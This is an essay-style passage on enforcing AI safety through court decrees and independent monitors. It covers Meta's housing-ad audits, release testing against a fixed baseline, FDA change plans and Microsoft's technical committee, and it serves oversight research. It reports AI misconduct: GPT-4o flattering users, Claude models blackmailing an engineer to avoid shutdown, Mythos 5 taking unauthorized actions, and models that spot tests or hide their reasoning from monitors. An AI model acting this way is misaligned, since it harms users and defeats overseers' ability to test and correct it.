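Whenever Meta can show a user an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Meta scores each ad by multiplying its bid by the predicted chance that the user will act on it, then adding a rating of the ad's quality. Meta usually sets the bid for the advertiser. The Variance Reduction System measures who has seen a housing ad so far and raises or lowers the bids for later users to make the ad's actual audience more like its eligible audience.

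The part that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of each user and the latest measurement of the gap, but does not receive any individual's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system succeeds, the result is the same as using race and sex directly.

Because the correction responds to results, Meta could replace the model that predicts clicks and keep the correction. But the correction is itself a trained model and might need retraining to work well with a new predictor. The agreement allowed this because it defined the system by its purpose without specifying an algorithm.

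The agreement required Meta to show the government any new targeting option for housing advertisers 30 days before adding it, and to get the court's approval if the government objected. Meta had no such duty before replacing a delivery model, so if a new model made the gap worse, the government would learn of it from a later compliance report.

A shortfall could last about a year before the judge heard of it. Meta reported every four months, and the agreement let the parties begin its dispute procedure once the reviewer had found that Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods. The reviewer's reports came out about two months after each period ended, and the government then had to allow at least 60 days for talks. In a year, an AI developer might replace its main model three times.

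### What the reviewer verified

The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department accepted. The department's web page on the case lists five reports. The table shows results from four of them for ads with more than 1,000 views, with targets in brackets. It omits the report of 30 October 2023, which covered May to August of that year.

| Period | Report | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race, within 10% | Race, within 5% |
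|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 29 June 2023 | 89.7% (82.6%) | 81.6% (73.2%) | 77.2% (72.2%) | 56.7% (54.3%) |
| Sept–Dec 2023 | 1 March 2024 | 94.8% (91.7%) | 86.9% (84.5%) | 82.3% (81.0%) | 63.4% (61.0%) |
| Jan–Apr 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 95.5% (91.7%) | 87.5% (84.5%) | 82.9% (81.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) |
| May–Aug 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 95.1% (91.7%) | 89.0% (84.5%) | 85.5% (81.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

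Meta met every target in these four periods, including those for ads with at least 300 views. Guidehouse recalculated the figures by applying the same formula to the totals Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals, because Guidehouse did not have the records of individual views behind them.

Because the underlying records were not available, Guidehouse tested the steps that produced the totals by inventing a set of users and ads and comparing Meta's processing of them with its own. It did this from its first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), onward. In that first test, it also examined the random noise that Meta adds to its racial estimates to protect privacy. Without the noise, 54.2% of the invented ads came within 5%. With it, an average of 32.9% did over 30 runs, so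 the noise made Meta's results look worse.

The noise also made the scores of single ads unreliable. One invented ad scored from 2.9% to 26.3% on identical data. The share of ads within 5% was much steadier, ranging from 30.1% to 35.0% across the 30 runs, which is a good reason to set a target for thousands of ads together. Guidehouse's October 2024 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* identified circumstances in which the noise could instead make Meta's results look better than they were, but concluded that these did not undermine its verification.

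While looking into the results of the invented data, Meta discovered a fault in how it measured the eligible audience. It used a sample of users, normally 6,000, but its sampling software often returned too few. Guidehouse's March 2024 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reported that only 73.2% of samples collected in late November and December 2023 were complete. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. Guidehouse estimated the maximum amount by which the fault could have inflated the results and found that Meta would still have met its targets, though by little more than one percentage point on race.

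The next review found that Meta's calculation had omitted some housing ads that advertisers had also labeled as credit or employment ads. Meta still passed when Guidehouse added them back, according to Guidehouse's June 2024 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*. These were small mistakes in the surrounding software, like the one that caused Microsoft's missing choice screen, but Meta, unlike Microsoft at the time, had an outside reviewer checking its compliance.

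### What outside researchers measured

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports what appears to be the only independent measurement of the system. The four researchers bought pairs of identical ads, including some for golf and a hair product, and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads ran for a day on a budget of $20 each, with audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records.

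With the system, the racial gap fell from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The sex gap was usually small even without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, which was the baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. This meant those ads were bound to look fairly close to the baseline. But a separate estimate, based on how many voters Meta had matched to accounts, gave almost the same baseline, so the finding is probably sound.

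A further test compared housing ads with employment and credit ads, to which Meta had extended the system voluntarily, without a commitment that a court could enforce. When the researchers labeled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, about 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, 55% to 60% did, not far below the 60% to 65% for the ad without any label. This was one ad, repeated with three audiences, but it suggests that the system changed delivery much less where Meta had no binding targets. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raised the concern that ads for opportunities outside these three categories might still reach people unequally.

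Imana and colleagues also found that the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost advertisers 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. A simpler method, splitting the budget equally among four groups of users, generally reached more people in every group for the same money. The decree left the method to Meta, which chose one that raised advertisers' costs and reduced users' access to the ads.

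The wording of the targets also left gaps. Because they counted views instead of people, an ad seen once by each of 100 men and 100 times by one woman would score as balanced. Every ad also counted equally, so Meta could have met the racial target while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected, though the researchers did not show that it had. In a sample of political ads, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all views.

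### After the last published report

The decree called for at least five more four-monthly reviews after August 2024, but none appears to be public. The Justice Department last updated its case page on 21 January 2025, the day after the change of administration. Guidehouse may have continued its work out of public view, because the agreement required it to send its findings only to the department and Meta, and nobody had a duty to publish them.

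Neither side appears to have announced an extension, an enforcement action or what would happen to the system when the decree expired. Since 27 June 2026 Meta has had no duty under the decree to keep the system running. The government could still sue over later discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, but it would have to prove its case from the beginning.

Meta changed the technology behind its ads while the decree was in force. *The Meta Lattice update is driving real performance lift across Meta* (Wiltz, 2026), a marketing agency's blog post, describes major upgrades to the system that ranks and delivers ads. Those upgrades would have been a useful test of whether a safeguard outlasts the model it was built for, but without published figures for that period, outsiders cannot tell whether the gaps widened.

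By August 2024, 68.8% of the larger ads were within 5% on race, against a target of 61.0%. A new model could have lowered that share by nearly eight points without violating the decree, which had no clause requiring new models to be no less protective than the ones they replaced.

### Why housing ads were an easier case

A decree covering successor models needs a measure that, like this one, does not depend on how the system is built. Meta compared the audience that saw each ad with the audience eligible to see it, so the baseline stayed current whatever model was in use, unlike a fixed set of test questions for a chatbot.

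Meta's computers could also count every view, and nobody had to judge whether a particular view was harmful. Ardley's decree would depend on graders judging a sample of Wren's answers, and the two sides could dispute the grades.

The parties also knew which harm to look for. They measured sex and estimated race, although the Act also protects religion, disability and families with children. If a new model had started steering ads away from parents, the decree's figures might not have changed. Similarly, a more capable AI model may pose a danger that nobody thought to measure when the parties signed.

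Finally, Meta could correct an imbalance after it appeared, whereas Ardley could not make up for giving one teenager dangerous instructions by refusing to give them to the next. The researchers saw Meta's system take effect a few hours after an ad started running, and an ad that has reached too many men in the morning can reach more women in the afternoon.

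## Testing each new model before it replaces the old one

Because Ardley cannot take back a dangerous answer, Clause B requires it to test every new version of Wren before users get access. A release test compares the new model with a baseline, the level of safety testers measured on the old one, and the result determines whether Ardley may release the new model. Developers already run their own tests before a release, but a model can pass them and still be less safe than the one it replaces.

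### An update that passed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

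In OpenAI's usual checks, the update had scored well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns.

OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. A decree should therefore require a test of the finished model, since testing each change separately would have missed this fault. OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a good reason for Clause B to cover every change.

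### Whether safety carries over

Developers report some losses of oversight themselves, often in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two examples of models that are harder to oversee than their predecessors. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Software that reads a model's reasoning to catch misconduct would therefore catch less after either upgrade, even if it kept running.

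Safety training can also fail when people start using models in a new way. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That training had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models worked as agents with tools.

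Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the fault in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and showed an AI declining to misbehave cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for the good conduct cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on a separate automated audit, so a release test made up only of such cases would have passed a model whose conduct elsewhere had barely changed.

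Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, carried over better, with equal results on the test and better results on the audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, also helped, and the benefit lasted through a further round of training. That round was aimed at making the model harmless, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit would last through months of training in programming. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the methods work at larger scales.

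Repeating the same safety training on a retrained model can produce different results, and an experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggests why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they gave two models identical final training in good conduct, but the models could still end up with different values, depending on the documents they had learned from earlier.

The best evidence that a good training method can outlast the model it was made for, at least for faults that researchers can already measure, comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents invented training methods to fix ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Lindsey was more pessimistic in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes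 poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Confidence in one model may not transfer to the next. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* on its models includes the argument that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend) unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

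METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. But if a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, its safety is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

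### A release test for Wren

The following schedule, with hypothetical numbers, turns Clause B into a procedure:

Under the decree, Ardley must keep a working copy of Wren 4 and its filters as they stood on the day the court entered the decree. Testers must run each new model and Wren 4 on the same realistic conversations about self-harm, including attempts to get around the safeguards, through the service as users receive it. Graders must not know which model wrote an answer. Testers must replace a third of the conversations each year, and Ardley must not see half of them before a test or train any model on that half. A new model passes only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is less than 0.5 percentage points above Wren 4's. Ardley must then offer it to 1% of adult users for a week and to 10% for another week before offering it to everyone. If waiting would expose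 users to harm, Ardley may make a change before testing it, but it must notify the state within 24 hours, record the reason and finish the test within 14 days.

Ardley has to keep Wren 4, not just its score, because the test conversations change. If testers wrote harder conversations in 2029 and Wren 7 failed 3% of them, nobody could tell whether Wren 7 was worse than Wren 4 without running Wren 4 on the same conversations. Storing the weights costs little, but Ardley would also have to keep the old software and suitable computers working.

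The conversations used to compare the two models should be hard enough that Wren 4 sometimes fails. If it failed in only 1 of every 2,000, testers would need a very large number of conversations to notice a change. They could compare the models on a set where Wren 4 fails 1% of the time, and check the fixed limit in Clause A on an ordinary mix. They should also vary the setting, including the AI's name, because Kutasov and colleagues found that a Claude model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. A business that runs Wren under its own brand might therefore get a less cautious assistant.

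Secrecy matters because published tests end up in training. Developers collect text from the internet, where people post and discuss test questions, and a company that wants to pass has a reason to train on similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Keeping half of the conversations secret also lets testers spot the problem, because a model that does much better on the open half has probably learned the questions.

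Ardley can fairly object that it cannot challenge questions it has never seen. The testers could publish the grading guide and sample questions in advance, then release each secret question when they retire it. Any conversation that passes through Ardley's ordinary servers leaves a record there, so testers should protect the secret half by running the models on an isolated copy of the service.

### How many conversations a test needs

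Because test results vary by chance, testers can only show that the new model is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The number of conversations they need to test depends on the failure rate, the margin and how often they will accept a wrong result.

Suppose both models really fail 1% of the time and the margin is 0.5 points. The parties accept a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin, and they want an equally safe model to pass 90% of the time. The standard formula is

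n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where n is the number of conversations for each model, p is the failure rate and d is the margin. The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance and 1.282 to the 90%. With p at 0.01 and d at 0.005, n is about 6,800. Wren 4 would fail about 68 times in such a test, and the new model could fail about 80 times and still pass.

| What the test has to show | Conversations needed |
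|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 points worse than a 1% baseline | 6,800 per model |
| Less than 0.25 points worse than a 1% baseline | 27,000 per model |
| Less than 0.05 points worse than a 0.05% baseline | 34,000 per model |
| Failure rate below 0.2%, with no comparison | 1,500 without a failure |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, with no comparison | 3,000 without a failure |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of conversations the test needs. Running both models on the same conversations can reduce that number, because the two models tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If half of each model's failures were on conversations where the other also failed, about 3,400 conversations would be enough.

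Testers cannot reach these numbers by rewording a few questions. Suppose they wrote ten versions each of 680 scenarios, for 6,800 conversations. If a model that failed one version was somewhat more likely to fail the others (a correlation of 0.2), they would need about 19,000 conversations, at ten per scenario, to learn as much as from 6,800 unrelated scenarios.

Allowing no failures is simple but harsh. A model that fails 0.05% of the time, half the 0.1% limit, would get through 3,000 conversations without a failure only about 22% of the time. Testers could allow one failure if they ran about 4,750 conversations.

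The burden of proof matters as much as the size of the test. Suppose the decree blocked a new model only if testing showed it was worse, and Ardley ran only 200 conversations. Wren 4 might fail twice and its successor six times. Chance could easily produce that difference, so Ardley could release the successor even though its failure rate might really have tripled. Under that rule, a smaller test would favor Ardley. The schedule instead requires Ardley to show that the new model is not much worse, so a small test makes release harder.

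Repeated attempts would weaken the test. A model that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Ardley could make trivial changes and try again until a model passed by chance. The decree should limit the number of attempts, require new questions for each, and require a record of every result, including failures.

Testing for several harms makes it more likely that a new model as safe as the old one will fail. If Wren had to pass separate tests for ten harms, and each passed an equally safe model 90% of the time, such a model would pass all ten only about 35% of the time. Raising the pass rate for each test to 99% would raise the chance of passing all ten to about 90%, but each test would then need about 12,500 conversations per model.

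Testers can rarely run many trials of an agent, because each one may take hours. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. A successor would need 59 runs without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below 5%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which is no longer its standard practice, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. A release test for agents also has to prevent the agent from affecting anything outside the test.

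### Why the baseline must not move

Suppose the decree compared each new model with the one just before it. If the original model failed 1% of the time, the first successor could fail 1.5% of the time, the next 2%, and so on. After ten releases the rate could be 6%, six times the original, although every model had stayed within 0.5 percentage points of its predecessor. If Ardley released a new model every four months, this would take a little over three years.

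An honest developer's models are unlikely to get worse by the full 0.5-point margin every time, because a model that much worse usually fails a test of 6,800 conversations. Smaller declines are a greater danger because a successor whose failure rate is 0.2 points above a 1% baseline passes about half the time, and ten such replacements would triple the rate to 3%. If every successor has to be within 0.5 points of Wren 4, its failure rate has to stay below 1.5%, however many models came between.

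The same problem arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that hardly works. Statisticians call this "biocreep", and the usual remedy is to compare new drugs with one whose benefit earlier trials established directly.

### Releasing in stages and fixing things fast

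OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o to everyone over two days, and the problem became clear only two days later. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but a release to a small group reveals only common faults. If Ardley gave a new model to 1% of Wren's 3 million minors for a month, it would reach 30,000. If one in 100 raised the subject of self-harm, Ardley would have about 300 relevant conversations, far too few to measure a 1% failure rate, and any failure would involve a real child. The schedule therefore starts with adults and relies on the test to catch rare harms.

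Urgent fixes need an exception from testing before release. If a trick for getting past Wren's refusals spread online, Ardley should be able to tighten its filter within the hour. It should still test the change afterward, since a stricter filter might also block a teenager who was asking for help. Ardley should only have to give notice when it returns to a model that has already passed. The record of exceptions lets the state see whether they have become routine, since a company that reported an emergency every week would in effect be releasing untested models.

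### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users. This could make a side-by-side comparison misleading if the new model recognizes tests more often than the old one. Suppose Wren 4 fails 1% of the time both in tests and in use, while its successor fails 1% of the time in tests and 4% in use. Their test results would match, so the successor would pass.

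The concern that a model may behave better because it recognizes a test is realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Auditors using the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 found cases in which the model thought it was being tested but didn't say so. In the dispute over Mythos 5, the UK institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from recognizing the test. If both had the same transcripts and still disagreed, a judge would be unlikely to settle such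 a question from test scores alone.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by adapting real conversations, with personal details removed, instead of inventing dramatic ones. They can also adjust the model's internal activity to counter its awareness of being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which this simple method worked better than more complex ones. A decree could require testers to repeat part of the comparison with that awareness suppressed and to use the worse of the two results.

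This requires access to the model's internals, which Ardley would not have for a bought-in model. Lindsey's team also does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Ardley should therefore also have graders check a sample of real conversations after release, and treat a large gap between the failure rates in testing and in real use as a sign that the test is no longer valid.

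### Dangers that nobody thought to test

A fixed set of tests can miss a fault that its writers didn't anticipate, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy. Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, pointed out that Anthropic's best tests of whether its models can automate AI research had saturated, meaning that models now score so well on them that the tests barely distinguish between them.

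When tests stop being informative, people have to rely more on judgment and may disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

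Comparison with the old model also fails when the new one has new abilities. If the next Wren could browse the web and send messages for a user, testers could not compare its rate of misuse with Wren 4's, because Wren 4 lacked those abilities. The decree would need a fixed limit for new abilities, as in Clause C, and a duty to write a test for each one before release. It should also give weight to the impressions of people who use the model for a few days. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to block launches based on such impressions even when test results were good. A court could not enforce an impression, but the decree could require Ardley to investigate and answer each concern these users put in writing before it releases the model.

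Testers need to check the live service as well as the model. According to the same commentary on Anthropic's assessment, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content. A test on a laboratory copy with every filter connected would not have revealed the gap. Testers should therefore also send harmless requests, written to trigger the filters, through the live service.

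### When delay keeps a safer model back

A release test can also do harm by delaying a safer model. If Wren 4 gives 100 dangerous answers a month and its successor would give 50, each week of testing would lead to about 12 extra dangerous answers. But the developer learns whether the successor is safer only by testing it. A successor that gave 200 a month would add 100 dangerous answers in its first month, twice as many as delaying the safer model for a month would.

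The test can be much shorter if the new model is much safer than Wren 4. If the new model fails 0.5% of the time and Wren 4 fails 1%, about 1,300 conversations per model are enough to show that the new model is within the margin. The decree could let testers check the results partway and stop early if they are good, provided that each early check uses a stricter standard. Otherwise, each extra check would give a model outside the margin another chance to pass.

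Running 6,800 conversations on each of two models takes little computer time, but grading them is slow. At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about 28 working weeks, while 30 people could finish in less than a week. AI graders would be faster still, with people checking a sample of their decisions. Even so, weekly updates would keep the testers permanently busy. American regulators have dealt with a similar problem in medical devices.

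### How the FDA clears changes to medical AI in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. A manufacturer of software that reads X-rays, for example, might have to return for a new review each time it retrains the model. In December 2022 Congress authorized the "predetermined change control plan", which lets the agency approve certain future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

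FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to AI. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, check and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Its methods section covers data, retraining, evaluation and how updates reach users. Under a 2024 draft for medical devices in general, the manufacturer also sets the criteria for each change in advance, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's note *FDA PreCheck* (2024). These recommendations are not legally binding.

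This would suit Ardley's routine updates. The state and Ardley could agree once on the conversations, the margin and the grading guide, and Ardley could then release every fine-tuned version of Wren that passed, without further argument. The U.S. Code lets the FDA require performance standards for changes to a device and notification if the changed device does not work as intended. A decree could include both requirements.

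The U.S. Code also sets the baseline when a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer may compare the new device only with the version the FDA originally cleared, not with versions changed under a plan. The FDA's rules are looser outside such plans. A manufacturer may compare its device with one that was itself cleared by comparison with an older device, so small losses can add up across products.

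The FDA keeps these plans narrow. Its 2024 draft called for "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify, according to the law firm King & Spalding. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) discussed a change involving heart-rhythm alarms in hospitals that the draft considered unsuitable for a plan, even though the change did not seem likely to create a new risk. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the final guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

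Software that looks for one disease has a single task, and doctors can usually establish the right answer. A chatbot will discuss almost anything, and its developer often learns what a new model can do only after training it, so nobody could list the changes in advance as precisely as the FDA expects. Ardley's decree could still use such a plan for fine-tuned updates and for distilled copies that gain no new abilities. The full release test would apply to models retrained with more computing power, models with a new architecture, models bought from another company and systems of several models. The state would have time to propose new questions before the testers begin.

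## Choosing the monitor and giving it access

A decree can appoint a monitor, an independent person or body that checks compliance and reports on it. The monitor would write the secret test conversations for Wren, run them on each new model and grade the answers. Ardley has too much at stake to do this alone, and few attorneys general employ people who could. The European Commission appointed nobody to check Microsoft's choice screen, and Microsoft's breach lasted fourteen months.

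### Who can only report and who can give orders

The powers a court's order gives a monitor matter more than the monitor's title. An auditor compares a company's figures or procedures with a stated standard and reports at set intervals. Other monitors follow compliance continuously, interview staff and recommend changes, as the lawyers and former police chiefs who oversee police departments do. A technical committee of engineers does similar work. None of them can give the company orders, so if it ignores their findings, the plaintiff has to go to the judge.

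A special master is an officer of the court with somewhat more power. Under the federal rules, a master can hold hearings, take evidence and penalize a party that withholds it. Only the judge can find contempt, and the judge normally has to reconsider any finding of fact a party disputes. A judge cannot appoint a master just because a case is difficult. In the 1997 dispute over Internet Explorer, the trial judge handed the case to Lawrence Lessig, a law professor. Microsoft objected, and the D.C. Circuit canceled the appointment because technical complexity did not justify it. But parties can consent to a master, so Ardley's decree could name one with technical training to settle disputed grades within days.

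A receiver takes over all or part of an institution and can hire, fire and spend money. Judges appoint receivers as a last resort, mostly in cases against governments. One judge put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver, and another created a "remediation manager" with similar powers at New York's Rikers Island jails. A judge would be unlikely to put an outsider in charge of an AI developer unless the developer had repeatedly defied orders.

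### Selection, pay and access

The table compares four monitors of technology companies. New Mexico asked for the last one in its suit against Meta over children's safety, but the judge refused.

| | Microsoft's technical committee, 2002–2011 | Reviewer of Meta's housing ads, 2022–2026 | Auditor of Meta's teen settlement, from 2026 | Monitor that New Mexico requested, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
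| Who chooses | Each side picks one member, and those two pick a third | Meta proposes, the Justice Department accepts | Meta and the states together | The court |
| Access | Staff, documents, systems and source code | Totals for each ad | Raw data | Internal systems and confidential reports from staff |
| Who sees the reports | The plaintiffs and Microsoft | The Justice Department and Meta | Confidential, with a public summary | The public |
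| Frequency and term | Every six months, for eight and a half years after extensions | Every four months, for about three and a half years | Every year for five years | Regularly, for at least five years |

Joint selection gives both sides a reason to trust the findings, but it can favor a candidate nobody objects to over one who will investigate thoroughly. The Microsoft judgment, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006), reduced that risk. Each side could object to the other's choice only for lack of expertise or a conflict of interest, and the court would appoint the third member if the first two could not agree on one. Letting the company propose a monitor is faster, but it rewards monitoring firms that companies are comfortable with. A monitor chosen by the plaintiff alone would probably be more vigilant, but the company would dispute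 its findings more often.

The company usually pays the monitor, since otherwise taxpayers would. The risk of a lenient monitor is greatest when the company also chooses the monitor and controls the fee. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator, which assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

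Microsoft paid the committee that monitored it but could not weaken it by withholding money. The plaintiffs approved the fees, and to contest a fee, Microsoft had to prove to the judge that it was unreasonable. Even if Microsoft won, it usually had to pay what the committee had spent on the dispute.

Access determines what a monitor can verify. Guidehouse, which reviewed Meta's housing ads, could confirm Meta's arithmetic but not the totals Meta used. Microsoft's committee had a permanent office on the company's campus and could question any employee. But employees could bring a lawyer, and a worried engineer is unlikely to volunteer a fault with a company lawyer in the room. According to Fortune (2026), New Mexico's proposed monitor would have received confidential reports from Meta's staff, which would have avoided that problem.

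Confidential reports encourage a company to show the monitor its weak points, and some findings, such as a trick that defeats Wren's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish. But published reports protect the public if the plaintiff loses interest. Without them, outsiders have had no figures on Meta's housing ads since August 2024. Microsoft's committee members could not make public statements, but the main results became public through the parties' regular status reports to the court. Ardley's monitor could publish each model's failure rate and the size of the test, and withhold the questions still in use.

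Setting the length of a monitor's term involves a similar tension. A long-serving monitor knows the company's systems, but it earns more if it keeps finding work to do. Microsoft's committee members served 30-month terms, after which the side that had picked a member could replace that member.

### What Microsoft's committee achieved

The committee had its greatest success with a successor product, Windows Vista. In the summer of 2004 the committee and the plaintiffs began discussing Vista with Microsoft, and before it went on sale they persuaded Microsoft to change it, particularly how it let users choose rival programs as defaults. Months before consumers received a test version of Internet Explorer 7, they also studied its new search feature. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008) called the committee one of the most successful parts of the judgments.

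The same case also used oversight from inside the company. The states that refused to settle in 2002 opposed a technical committee, so the court gave them a compliance committee of Microsoft's outside directors instead. These states later acknowledged the technical committee's value and hired an expert, Craig Hunt, to work alongside it. OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware also rely on a committee of directors.

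Even with this access, the committee spent years trying to get Microsoft to fulfill one duty. The judgment required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows PC exchanges information with Microsoft's server software. Rivals needed accurate instructions to make their own servers work equally well with Windows. The duty took effect in August 2002, and Microsoft assigned ten technical writers, who produced more than 5,000 pages in nine months. In early 2004, complaints arrived that the instructions were incomplete. After the committee investigated, the plaintiffs concluded that the instructions needed substantial revision.

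Microsoft agreed to fix the problems by early 2006, then admitted that it had underestimated the work. The committee kept finding faults faster than Microsoft could correct them. In May 2006 the U.S. Department of Justice recorded the plaintiffs' concern that Microsoft was failing to turn the committee's work into better instructions in time. That month Microsoft decided to rewrite much of the material, with more than 210 employees on the project. The decision came 28 months after the first complaint, long enough for a developer on a four-month cycle to release seven models.

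By January 2008 about 630 people were working on the instructions and on similar ones for the European Commission, and more than 900 faults were still open. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied" with the duty. She noted that Microsoft had not brought the problems to her and that the plaintiffs had found most of them through the committee. But nobody had asked her to find a violation, because the parties had negotiated a new plan each time.

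The committee also took over work Microsoft had promised to do. This produced better instructions, but a monitor that repairs a product ends up checking its own work. Ardley's monitor should report a fault in enough detail for engineers to reproduce it, then leave the repair to Ardley.

These delays prolonged the decree. In 2006 the parties agreed to extend the protocol duty and the committee by two years, to November 2009. In January 2008 the judge extended most of the states' other terms to the same date over Microsoft's objection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment* announced a further 18-month extension, to May 2011.

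Even in the last months, the committee's figures were hard to interpret. The committee had to stop submitting new faults on 1 January 2011, so its staff worked overtime in December to finish their review. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) reports 1,719 open faults at the end of November and 7,071 a month later. The number rose because the committee had read far more pages, not because the instructions had become worse, and it was finding about as many faults per page as before. If the decree had fined Microsoft for each open fault, the committee's overtime would have quadrupled the fine. An AI monitor should therefore report how many conversations it tested as well as how many failures it found.

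The two sides cleared the backlog, and the decree ended on 12 May 2011, three and a half years later than first planned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) called the committee and its staff "invaluable".

### Meta's auditor and the years without one

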